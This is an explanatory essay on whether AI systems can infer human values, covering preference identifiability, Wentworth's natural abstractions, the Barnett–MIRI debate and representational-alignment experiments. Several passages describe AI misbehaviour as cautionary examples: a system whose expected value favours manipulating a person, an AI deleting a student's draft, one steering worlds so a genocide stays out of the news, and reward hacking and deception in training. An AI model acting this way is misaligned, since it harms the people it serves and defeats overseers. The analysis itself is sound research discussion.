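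Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort such theorems by mechanism. They class Wolpert's theorems as limits on induction, where a learner has too little experience to choose among many models. They class the limit on deducing preferences as a case of indistinguishability, where no amount of data is enough. A general simplicity bias may be all a system needs to predict the man's behaviour, and a more capable system will predict it better. But all four accounts make the same predictions, so better prediction gives no reason to prefer one of them.

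Researchers already knew that a person's rewards are hard to pin down, even if the person is perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann trace the problem to Ng and Russell's work in 2000 and use Amin and Singh's 2016 classification of the ambiguity. Some of it is harmless, because adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change the order of preference. The rest arises when the observer has seen the person in too few environments, and watching optimal behaviour in a wide enough range of environments removes it. These answers are not enough once the person may be irrational.

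Recent papers make the older limits precise. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the noisy model of choice, in which

log [π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

The left side is what an observer can measure, so behaviour reveals only differences in Q between actions. As a result, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, behaviour determines a reward function only up to a "potential", an arbitrary number Φ(s) for each situation. The reward functions r and

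r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

lead to the same choices, where s′ is the next situation and β is a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole course of action the added terms cancel, except for −Φ at the starting point, which is the same for every plan. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that a normalisation, an extra condition on the reward function, then picks out a single representative. That is enough for many purposes, since all the candidates recommend the same behaviour in the environment where the person acted. The accounts of the man with the cake recommend different behaviour even there.

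Skalse and colleagues, among others, have studied this general situation, which researchers call partial identifiability. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose collecting all the reward functions that the feedback allows, which they call the feasible set, and choosing the option with the best worst-case result across that set. In the cake example, an assistant that minimizes its worst-case loss would serve no cake, because that plan never loses more than 1. This caution is useful when the feasible set is small. But if any planner is possible, the set contains every reward function, and even the best guarantee is poor.

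### Does the argument depend on the language or the measure?

Because program length depends on the programming language, Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result is false in some languages, such as one designed to give the right pair a one-character name. They therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as running a planner or flipping a sign need only a short program. This restriction seems fair, because a language that needed a long program to flip a sign would be very odd, and designing a language with a short name for the right pair would require already knowing the right pair.

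Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much either. Counting running time as well as length does little to penalize the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the planner's length still allows the greedy pair, whose planner is tiny, and limiting only the reward function's length still allows the creature of habit, whose reward function is empty. Requiring both halves to have similar lengths excludes the standard degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that treats the person as indifferent in half of all situations and as greedy in the other half.

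A better objection is that the right pair may be the shortest of all, contrary to the conjecture that it is longer. The degenerate pairs all contain the policy, and the shortest way to write down a person's policy might be to write down the person's real wants and real way of planning. The degenerate pairs would then be the right pair with something added. The theorem allows this, because it shows only that the degenerate pairs come within a small constant of the minimum. Under a Solomonoff prior, a right pair that was 20 bits shorter would start out about a million times as probable as a degenerate one.

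The objection also has an imperfect parallel in physics. One can describe the history of the universe by laws and starting conditions, or by a complete list of events with no laws, and nobody concludes that simplicity is useless for finding laws. However, a physicist can run an experiment to find out what happens under new conditions, and a bare list of past events does not help predict the result. For a person, π already includes the result of every such experiment, but the choice between accounts is still open.

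The paper's claim that every reward function fits a person's behaviour is certain. Its claim that a simplicity bias would favour a degenerate account is plausible but unproven, and depends on how people are built. If a brain kept its wants in one place and its planning in another, the shortest description of behaviour might well separate them too. It seems more likely that the brain has many interacting parts that do some of both, in which case even the shortest description leaves open which parts an assistant should serve and which it should correct. The sign problem remains in either case, since the two versions differ in length by only a few bits, which could favour either.

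### Speech, brains and shared judgement

In real life, we can observe more than whether a man eats cake. He might groan afterwards, "I wish I hadn't," which would seem to show that he is a dieter.

The groan is evidence about what the eater wants only if we assume that people's complaints about themselves are usually sincere. Groaning is itself behaviour, so the policy π includes it, and a contented eater's reward function can account for it with an extra entry. He might groan to seem disciplined in front of his wife. The assumption of sincerity is reasonable, and the inference may depend mostly on it, but we can't get it from the groan.

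Looking inside the brain provides more evidence than behaviour alone, because explanations that predict the same behaviour may differ about the mental process behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by losing, because his confidence makes her think he has the better hand. These two explanations predict the same call from exactly opposite reward functions.

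If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see what she wants. The version that wants money estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The version that wants Bob estimates it from his behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But reading the code works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and neurons have no labels. In an online exchange with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that it would help only with a further function that takes the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. A brain model does narrow the choice, though, because a planner that ignores its reward function is a poor description of a brain that can be seen weighing up options such as eating cake.

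People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they could not have learned from observing behaviour alone. These normative assumptions, as they call them, specify what counts as a preference or a mistake. How people acquire them is a separate question, but people's agreement suggests that the assumptions are not hopelessly complicated or personal. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a minimal set would let a system infer the rest from enough data.

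The essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* explains why such assumptions are needed even when predictions are good. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes an "intentional stance", in which one treats something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. The essay contrasts this with a preference stance, which one takes to find out what a person wants and satisfy it. An account can serve one purpose well and the other badly. For example, the self-saboteur account predicts the man's meals perfectly but is a poor guide to what he wants.

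Distinguishing persuasion from manipulation also requires normative assumptions. Suppose a man buys a product after a shop shows him a manipulative advertisement. He may want the product, or the advertisement may have disrupted his planner without changing what he wants, and his behaviour fits both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides a person's reward function R when it puts the person in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret under R. They show that a system may have an incentive to do this even if it assigns nearly all probability to the right R.

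Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a system gives 99% probability to a man's ordinary wants and 1% to the hypothesis that he wants whatever it can talk him into wanting. Leaving him alone is worth 10 under either hypothesis. Talking him into an obsession that is very easy to satisfy is worth 9.95 under the first and 100 under the second. The expected value of manipulating him is therefore 0.99 × 9.95 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.85, which is more than 10, so the system manipulates him. It has a further reason to intervene if the person is irrational. If the man with the cake is a dieter, the assistant gains 1 a day for him by making the evening decision for him, whether or not he would accept that.

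### Learning a person's biases

If a system lacks only knowledge of the planner, it might learn the planner from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests this approach. It gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A model that assumes the wrong bias, such as a strong preference for immediate rewards, might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. An AI system acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

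Shah and colleagues accept that a system can't learn an arbitrary planner, so they assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough by itself, since somebody who always minimises −R behaves just like somebody who always maximises R. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal, or that the system has the person's true reward function for some of the tasks.

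In the cake example, assuming that the man is close to optimal rules out the self-saboteur, who does as badly as he can. But it also favours the contented eater over the dieter, because the contented eater makes no mistakes. Knowing some of the man's rewards can favour the dieter. Suppose the system knows that he wants to catch an early train and sees him stay up late every night. It learns that he gives in to temptation in the evening, and if he plans about cake as he plans about sleep, he is probably a dieter. The assumption that he wants to catch the train has to come from something other than his behaviour and a preference for simplicity.

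In the experiments, simulated people moved around a small grid with rewards and hazards. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them, and some gave in to nearby temptations. A neural network modelled how they planned. When some of the rewards were known, the system first trained the network on the tasks with those rewards, then held the network fixed and searched for rewards that would explain behaviour in the other tasks. When the system relied on the assumption that people plan near-optimally, it learned the planner and rewards together, with a bias towards rational planning.

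Learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network only approximated a planner, and the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit, even when the system was given some of the rewards. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning from data with what psychologists already know about human biases. The approximation errors came from the network of the time, so a more capable learner should reduce them, though it would still need one of the added assumptions.

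Later work gives some hope that imperfect assumptions can be good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) finds that, under certain conditions, a model of the person does not have to be perfect. A more accurate model then always gives more accurate estimates of the rewards, and in simulations small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in those estimates. *Human irrationality* (2021) even has an example in which a bias helps. Two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, and so reveals nothing about the rewards, while an optimist risks the hole to reach the larger one. This helps only an observer who knows that the person is an optimist.

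Economists also sometimes assume part of the answer in order to learn the rest. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* discusses cases where the observer can treat the reward as known, such as when a serving player gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing. Knowing the reward makes it easier to work out what the player believes, just as knowing that the man wants to catch his train makes it easier to work out how he plans.

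### The cost of agreeing on many values

If people can tell a system what they value, how much would they have to say? *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some AI, about M tasks. Each task has its own objective, a function f that scores every possible state of the world between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state the world is in, exchange messages and update their beliefs. They agree on a task when, with probability above 1 − δ, their expected scores differ by no more than ε, and they have to agree on all M tasks.

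Nayebi proves that, in the worst case, any method of communicating needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. "Worst case" means that there are some objectives and starting beliefs for which no method can use fewer. The bound is striking because it grants the agents so much. They are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and send messages without noise. More intelligence therefore cannot remove this cost.

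Nayebi concludes from this that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and that developers should concentrate on a small set of values that people can agree on. The formula supports that conclusion only if M, the number of objectives, is enormous. With one person, one system, a thousand values and a tolerance of 0.01, it gives 1,000 × 4 × log₂(100), or about 26,600 bits. That is about 3 kilobytes, which would be no obstacle, though the true figure depends on a constant that the bound leaves open. The task would become intractable if each of an exponentially large number of situations needed its own objective, but people do not seem to store a separate value for every situation.

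A stronger bound applies to a narrower class of conversations, in which no single message changes beliefs too abruptly and the agents first settle on common starting beliefs by a particular method. It is on the order of

M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)),

where D is the number of possible states in the smallest task, and ν is the prior distance, which measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. D grows very fast. Thirty yes-or-no features already give about a billion states, and with ν = 0.1, a single task and two agents, the formula comes to roughly 430 million bits. Nayebi also gives a method that always reaches agreement, using at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, so agreement is possible in principle.

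Limited computing power makes the problem much worse. If agents can learn about each other's beliefs only by drawing random samples, and their beliefs differ by ν, they sometimes need at least on the order of 1/ν samples. If they disagree only about a one-in-a-million disaster, they may need about a million samples to discover the disagreement. Nayebi infers that some reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting flaws in its objective, is inevitable in large state spaces, and recommends testing the dangerous cases deliberately instead of sampling evenly. Asking directly about the disaster would take far fewer samples, but only if someone has already thought of that disaster.

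Nayebi's limit is separate from Armstrong and Mindermann's. In Nayebi's model, the objectives are given from the start, and the difficulty is how much communication it takes to agree on their expected scores. In the cake example, there are only two choices to describe, but nobody can tell which objective is the man's. Agreement in Nayebi's sense also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the man and his assistant could agree to within ε on a mistaken estimate of how much he will enjoy the cake. The bounds count bits without specifying when the system has to receive them. Human-written text could supply many of them before the conversation begins, and a system that has learned from such text may start with a much smaller ν.

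## Whether a good world model already contains human values

A system that has learned from a lot of human writing may already have most of what it needs to work out what people value. A concept of caring about hens helps it predict what a woman who buys free-range eggs will do when their price rises, or what her sister will say about her shopping. The inductive bias that leads a learner to the concept of a recession should lead it to this one too, since both concepts improve its predictions. This is the best argument that representing values requires no special biases.

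Learning from human writing also partly addresses the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which says that behaviour and a preference for simplicity are not enough to separate a person's wants from their mistakes. People often write that somebody ate the cake against his better judgement. A system that predicts such sentences has to model how people tell a want from a lapse, so it learns the normative assumptions they use as facts about people. It still needs an instruction to apply those assumptions when it decides what to serve someone, but the instruction can be much shorter than the assumptions themselves.

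### How many bits values take

Conditional complexity makes this more precise. Let W be a world model and V a full specification of what somebody values. The shortest program for both has length

K(W, V) ≈ K(W) + K(V | W),

with an error that grows only with the logarithm of the lengths involved. On its own, V may be very long. Yudkowsky argues in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* that a finite message could describe every judgement a person would make, but that finite does not mean small. A good world model already has the concepts that V refers to, so K(V | W) may be small even if K(V) is enormous. The difference between the two is the information that her values share with knowledge of the world.

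Suppose that W contains a numbered list of a million candidate concepts, and that one of them is exactly what she values. A program for V then needs only some code that reads the list and the number of the right entry, which takes

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20 bits.

The figure of a million is a guess, but even a billion candidates would take only 30 bits. If her values were a blend of 100 concepts, each with a weight on a scale of 128 steps, specifying them would take 100 × (20 + 7) = 2,700 bits, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text.

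Alignment researchers have had similar ideas. A commenter on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* says that the objective's complexity conditional on the world model is what matters. The post quotes a page from the AI alignment website Arbital, which conjectures that a rule for working out V from evidence could be much shorter than V. The page adds that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for such a rule had quickly failed.

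The estimate depends most on whether the list includes the right concept. A model might have entries for free-range labels, for shoppers who pay extra for animal welfare, and for what people say about hens in surveys, but none for this woman's concern. Twenty bits would then pick out the nearest entry. That may be good enough for shopping, but it is more worrying for a powerful system, which could find the situations where the nearest entry differs from her real concern, as in Soares's example of the animatronic dolls.

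The estimate also assumes that the list is easy to read. Something in training has to do the equivalent of writing "entry 418,207" for the network, and the code for reading the list requires additional bits.

Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one entry in a million only if each answer rules out half of the remaining candidates. "What a person values" and "what a person tells others they value" have the same answer to nearly every question, so choosing between these two may be much harder than ruling out all the others.

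A good world model may allow a short description of human values, but that is no reason to expect a learner to settle on them in particular, because many mistaken values have descriptions just as short. Twenty bits are also enough to pick out any of the other 999,999 entries. In a learner with a simplicity bias, common concepts probably get shorter codes than rare ones. If "cheapest" took 10 bits and "hen welfare" took 20, the learner would start out favouring "cheapest" by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand to one.

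### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* gives a reason to think that the list would be both readable and complete enough. It begins with a case where the list would be useless. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, so in a sense it would contain their values, just as the people themselves do. But nobody could point to the values, because the simulation represents only molecules. It lacks what Wentworth calls the embedding, a specification of which features of the model correspond to the values, and predictive power alone does not supply one.

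Likewise, a molecular simulation of a forest has no entry for "tree". Yet neural networks trained to predict often end up with simple embeddings of trees, such as one neuron or one direction in activation space. This happens across many architectures and datasets, so Wentworth looks for the explanation in trees as well as in networks.

The explanation is the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction, in Wentworth's sense, is a summary of the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The exact position of a molecule in a tree affects the air nearby, but random motion soon swamps the effect, so the position is useless for predicting anything far away. The tree's species and height do help with distant predictions, for instance about other trees. A concept is a natural abstraction if it captures all the information that is relevant at a distance and does not depend much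 on how one defines "distance". A learner with limited capacity cannot track every molecule, so it has to use summaries, and the hypothesis predicts that different learners will settle on roughly the same ones.

Wentworth argues that human values can be part of a natural abstraction even if they are habits that evolution left behind by accident. His example is "tree", which he considers a natural abstraction even though trees are also a messy product of evolution. He thinks "human" is one too, and that values are part of the information it carries, roughly as branching patterns are part of the information carried by "tree". He gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction end up with a simple embedding of human values.

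Wentworth later narrowed this claim in a forum comment, explaining that the 70% was mainly about the inputs to human values, the things people care about, and that he had since raised it to 85% or more. He was less certain that values themselves are a natural abstraction. For the egg buyer, hens, pain and money could all be natural abstractions that any good learner finds, but how much money she would give up for a hen's comfort is a fact about her that affects little else. A learner could therefore have every concept it needs without already representing how she weighs them.

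### Wentworth's odds

*Alignment By Default* considers whether a system would have a simple embedding of human values, and then whether further training on data about what people want would make the system use it. All such data are only a proxy for those values. For example, a system that fits ratings perfectly has learned to please raters.

Wentworth hopes that the data might be too poor for this to happen. Suppose the ratings are so noisy that they fit both "what the shopper values" and "what raters tick". If the system already has a simple embedding of the first concept but would have to build the second, it may use the first, so that a model of human values serves, in Wentworth's phrase, "as a proxy for our proxy". This only works if the data are good enough to point towards values but too poor to reveal how people collected them. Wentworth admits that there may be no range of data quality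 that meets both conditions, and that for most training objectives even a little data is enough to distinguish the proxy from human values. A more capable learner probably needs less data to notice the difference, so any such range may narrow as capability grows.

If human values have a simple embedding in the model, Wentworth puts the chance of success by this path at 10–20%. Multiplying by the 70% chance of such an embedding gives 7–14%. The essay's overall figure is about 10%, and perhaps half that in the long run, when AI systems have to design their successors. He thinks the most likely failure is deception, including unintentional deception, in which developers keep the systems that appear to work. These are one person's guesses, but he sees more risk in training than in whether the model represents human values. He thinks learned models probably contain those values in a usable form,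 yet even when they do, he expects ordinary training to miss them at least four times in five.

Developers might instead search a trained network for the embedding and use it directly. Wentworth takes this seriously but points out that nobody knows what type of object to look for, so researchers might not recognise the embedding if they found it.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that the type is unclear because people value things they infer and never observe, which statisticians call latent variables. Someone buying eggs sees a label and a price, but she cares about how the hens live, which is a variable in her own model of the world.

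The essay treats a person as an ideal agent who picks the action a that maximises

E[u(X) | a],

where u is the person's utility function, X stands for the latent variables, and E is an average taken with the person's own beliefs. An observer can at best see the choices that come out of this formula, which depend on the person's estimate of X. But the person wants X itself to be good. The shopper does not want to believe that the hens are well while they suffer.

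Wentworth's main example is an AI that shows a person pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. The person notices the genocide and ranks the world low only if the pictures include news of mass graves. The AI concludes that people dislike news of genocide, so it aims for worlds where the killing stays out of the news. Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve this, because nobody can foresee all the effects of an action. Some actions may not fit into the person's model of the world at all, just as a medieval farmer could hardly rank options for genetic engineering.

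Choices also reveal nothing about how much people value things that those choices don't affect. The shopper may care about hens in a country she will never buy from, but her receipts won't show it. More generally, people care about far more than they can demonstrate through their actions, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He argues that human values have a generative structure, which would let a system work out some values from others.

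In the worst case, the latent variable corresponds to nothing in the real world. Wentworth imagines somebody who wants ghosts to be happy, and not just to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts. A system that adopts this person's world model will make bad predictions, while one that uses a better model will have no variable to plug into the person's utility function.

This obstacle is different from the one Armstrong and Mindermann found. They allowed for irrational people, whereas Wentworth's agent is perfectly rational and its values are still hard to locate. The obstacle matters for the 20-bit estimate because "the right concept is on the list" means that the system's world model has a counterpart for each variable in the person's world model. Trees and hens seem likely to have counterparts, because they are real patterns useful to any good predictor. It is much less clear what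 the counterpart of dignity, fairness or a life well lived would be, or how anyone would check that the system had found it.

### What GPT-4's moral judgement refuted

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett tests whether human values have been identified by asking whether people have a function they can consult about which outcomes are good. He thinks GPT-4 came close to passing this test because its answers have a "fidelity approaching an average human", though he does not claim that it cares about human values. He concludes that identifying values is easier than MIRI had expected.

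Barnett has some evidence for his account of what MIRI researchers used to expect. In 2010 Yudkowsky approvingly quoted a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted that AI would be this good at language so early. In a 2017 talk, Soares described a magic broom that floods a room because its instructions said only to fill a cauldron, and he called this fairly realistic. Barnett does not expect near-future AIs to fail in that way.

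Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He argues that complexity matters because a developer might get a single bit into a system's preferences by luck, but values take many bits to specify, and all of them have to end up in the part of the system that chooses actions.

Another commenter reduced the dispute to description length. Yudkowsky's side holds that values are a small target, which training will not hit by chance. Barnett's side answers that a very short message, "call GPT and ask it what's good", now points to roughly human values. Barnett accepted this as a reasonable summary. A critic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short, since a ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits and the person who answers has a complete set of human values. Short pointers to human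 values therefore existed before GPT, and nobody thought they had solved the problem.

Barnett's defenders rightly reply that a person on the phone is slow, lacks context and may not understand the decision, while a language model can be part of the system that is deciding and use the same world model. This difference removes one old worry, that a system would have no usable grasp of human values until it was too powerful to correct. It doesn't settle what happens when a powerful optimiser searches for outcomes that the function rates highly, including any it rates highly by mistake.

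Some of the disagreement is about what "human values" means. If it means the judgements people give when asked, GPT-4's written answers were already close. If it means what people would conclude after much longer reflection, with new ideas and arguments, a model that matches today's average judgement may still be far off. Barnett reads Yudkowsky's early essays as being about ordinary judgements, which seems right for the essay on wishes.

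A commenter on MIRI's side argued that ordinary moral talk is the wrong thing to extract. Developers would want a system to have properties such as low impact and corrigibility, which means accepting correction from people, and the commenter claimed that the training data lacks these because humans don't hold those values. Others answered that people write about following instructions and leaving things as they found them, so the data does contain the concepts. Their argument is stronger on whether a model can represent these values, since it can learn the concept of a value that nobody holds.

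One participant challenged people who claim that a model like GPT-4 only predicts preferences, and has none of its own, to say what evidence about its inner workings supports this. Vojta Kovarik, who broadly agrees with MIRI, granted that current language models do care about people's preferences, but said the difficulty is getting powerful systems to care robustly. He would change his mind if developers could make models that resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) without extra filters on the input or output.

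Stephen McAleese points out in the same thread that developers have built a reward model from a pretrained language model, so it should contain everything the language model knows. If so, the concepts from pretraining are available to the component that scores behaviour. Which of those concepts the scores track still depends on the ratings and the inductive bias, as in Wentworth's story about noisy data.

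### Human-like representations

Measurements of how much a learner's concepts matter for learning values would make arguments of this kind easier to judge, and Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) made some in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They define representational alignment as the agreement between two agents about which things are similar. This definition covers only concepts, so two agents could be aligned in this sense and still want quite different things.

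Their motivating example is a household robot that steals candy and gets a mild rebuke. Its owner would like it to infer that other harmful acts are bad too, without having to try them. Whether it does depends on which acts it treats as similar. In the simplest case, the robot has feedback y₁ and y₂ on two actions, and its prediction for a new one is

c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + d),

where c is the similarity of the new action to each of the old ones, and d is the similarity of the old ones to each other. Suppose that both old actions scored −1 and d is 0.5. A robot that sees the new act as similar (c = 0.6) predicts −0.8 and avoids it. A robot that sees little resemblance (c = 0.15) predicts −0.2, close to neutral, and may well try it.

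For the main experiment, the researchers took 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper", and had people rate them from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness. Between them, another 200 people judged the similarity of all 1,225 pairs of actions. The researchers also obtained similarity judgements from 20 language models and gave each model's judgements to a simple learning agent, which could not change them. The agent spent 1,000 steps choosing among 25 of the actions, with noisy human ratings as its reward. It then chose among the other 25 without any feedback.

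Agents with more human-like similarities generally did better on the unseen actions. Across models, the correlation between representational alignment and average score was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty, 0.35 for fairness and 0.23 for enjoyability. Agreement with people about how the unseen actions resembled the seen ones mattered most, and for morality its correlation with the score was 0.77. Alignment didn't reliably help agents predict how difficult an action is, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person. Blending a model's similarities with the human ones improved performance for every model, which suggests that the similarities themselves affect performance.

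A control experiment shows that human-like concepts are not better for every task. It tested an agent that treated actions as similar if their descriptions were about equally long. On unseen actions, this agent scored 52 for morality, compared with 71 for an agent that used human similarities, and it chose bad actions 438 times in 1,000 steps, compared with 18. But when the reward was the length of the description, the length-based agent scored 80 during learning and the human-like agent scored 70. This illustrates the no-free-lunch lesson, since human similarities are an inductive bias that suits human ratings.

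GPT-4 had the highest correlation with people's similarity judgements, at 0.40, followed by GPT-4o at 0.36. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 0.15, below several much smaller models, so the ordering does not simply follow capability. Even GPT-4 was far from matching people's judgements. All of these models are now old, and the measure relies on one prompt asking how "related" two actions are, which is not quite what people were asked to judge.

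Language models chose well even when their similarity judgments agreed poorly with people's. In a further test, nine models picked actions directly, with the earlier rewards listed in the prompt. Most averaged fewer than one immoral choice per run, and the correlation between representational alignment and reward fell to 0.1. Wynn and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to a ceiling effect, since developers had already trained these models extensively on human preferences. Models whose similarity judgments were closer to people's gave slightly more human-like moral ratings.

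The experiments support the idea that an agent with the right concepts can learn human values from little data, because ratings of 25 actions were enough to do fairly well on 25 others. They don't test whether an agent would adopt those values, since each agent was built to maximise the human ratings. The test was also narrow. All 50 actions came from one category of a dataset about justice, and the ratings were averages over English-speaking internet users in the United States, which leaves out the disagreements that make values hard to learn.

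### Capable without being human-like

Earlier work by two of the same researchers suggests that capable systems need not come to share human concepts. If they always did, the biases of general intelligence would be enough for representing values. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) studied few-shot learning, or learning a new category from a handful of examples.

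Their theory imagines Alice teaching Bob about an object that only she can see. She answers questions of the form "is it more like this or more like that?" If Bob's sense of similarity differs from hers on a fraction ε of such questions, each answer carries

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. With perfect agreement this is 1 bit. At ε = 0.1 it is 0.53 bits, and at 0.3 only 0.12. If Bob were trying to pick out one concept in a million from such answers, he would need at least 20 of them with perfect agreement, about 38 with 10% disagreement, and about 168 with 30%. At ε = 0.5 the answers are worthless. Beyond that they become useful again, because a Bob who nearly always disagrees with Alice can reverse what she tells him. The theory therefore predicts a U-shape, with good learning at both high and low alignment and poor learning in between.

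To test this, the researchers compared 491 image-recognition models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They measured how well each model learned new categories from 1 to 80 examples. They also looked at performance on photographs that fool most models, and on artistic renditions and sketches of familiar objects. The table gives the average accuracy of the five most aligned models, the five closest to the mean alignment and the five least aligned.

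| Test | Highest alignment | Medium alignment | Lowest alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most models | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Artistic renditions | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

Few-shot learning showed the same U-shape, and alignment explained about 20% of the variation in how well different models learned from a single example. The effect was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the images that people had judged. The theory probably doesn't explain the left arm of the U, because there is no sign that the least human-like models systematically reverse human judgements. Models of one design, BEiT, had very low alignment but learned new categories well, possibly because they had found other useful features.

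Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-like representations are often sufficient, but not necessary, for recognising objects and learning quickly. They add that human concepts may be the wrong ones to copy for problems such as protein folding. However, systems learned human ratings of actions better when their concepts were like ours. Representing values may therefore need a bias that general capability allows but does not require. Language models are a more hopeful case than image models, because they learn from text in which people have already sorted the world into human categories.

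### The obliqueness thesis

So far, the argument has treated W and V as separate things, a world model and a set of values that refers to it. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, doubts that agents divide up in this way. Her target is a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, due to Yudkowsky, which holds that an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder to create than the goal is to compute. Taylor takes this to mean that the length of an agent's code is roughly

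K(intelligence) + K(goal) + a constant.

The formula at the start of this section casts doubt on that. If a goal reuses concepts that the agent needs anyway, it adds K(V | W) to the agent's complexity, which can be much less than K(V). Some combinations of intelligence and goals are then more natural than others. Taylor also rejects the opposite view, "diagonality", on which all agents converge on the same final goals as they become more intelligent. On the obliqueness thesis, which lies between these views, intelligence tends to change values without making them all the same.

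Taylor's first argument starts from the limits of computation. Textbook rationality requires an agent to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximise expected utility, which no real computer can do exactly in a complex environment. Real agents therefore approximate, and weak agents do so badly, so their preferences may be inconsistent. Somebody who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and, after three swaps, have the original drink and three fewer pennies. A more intelligent agent has reason to remove such loops, which brings its preferences closer to a consistent utility function. If that is right, one cannot hold an agent's values fixed while raising its intelligence, because the weak agent had no consistent values to begin with.

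One objection is that this affects only the form of the values. An agent that makes its preferences consistent could end up ranking either tea or juice first, and a consistent agent can still want almost anything. Taylor agrees that consistency leaves the goal open, and uses this against diagonality. But the objection is a bigger problem for the argument against orthogonality, because a defender of orthogonality cares mostly about content. The argument shows that very stupid agents cannot have perfectly coherent goals, which few people would dispute, but not that very intelligent agents lean towards any particular goal.

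Another objection is that people have many goals they cannot achieve, so an agent can have a goal that is intractable for it. Taylor answers that the agent must at least be able to represent the goal. An animal that cannot do mathematics will not value elegant proofs, and one without a fairly complex brain is unlikely to have the values of a social species.

A defender might also say that even a weak agent could be a proper Bayesian if it treated unproved mathematical statements as uncertain, like tomorrow's weather. Taylor's reply uses logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which programs bet on them. Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted, and their probabilities can settle at many different levels. These probabilities still shift as the algorithm makes them consistent with everything else it works out, so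 although they look like free choices, as values are supposed to be, they do not stay fixed as a separate value component should. A commenter objected that a goal that depends on an undecidable statement is hard to compute, and Yudkowsky's formulation already makes an exception for such goals.

Different combinations of beliefs and values can also produce the same choices. Suppose the shopper thinks there is a 50% chance that the free-range label is honest. Buying those eggs is worth 4 to her if it is and −2 if it isn't, and the cheap box is worth 0 either way. The expected value of the free-range eggs is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, so she buys them. A second shopper gives honesty a probability of 2/3 but values the eggs at only 2 if the label is honest, with her other values the same. Her expected value is 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, so she buys them too. Taylor proves that doubling the weight of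 any set of possible worlds and halving the utilities in them leaves every choice unchanged. An agent's choices alone therefore don't uniquely separate its beliefs from its values. This is suggestive at best, since the agent could have a clear internal division that its choices don't reveal.

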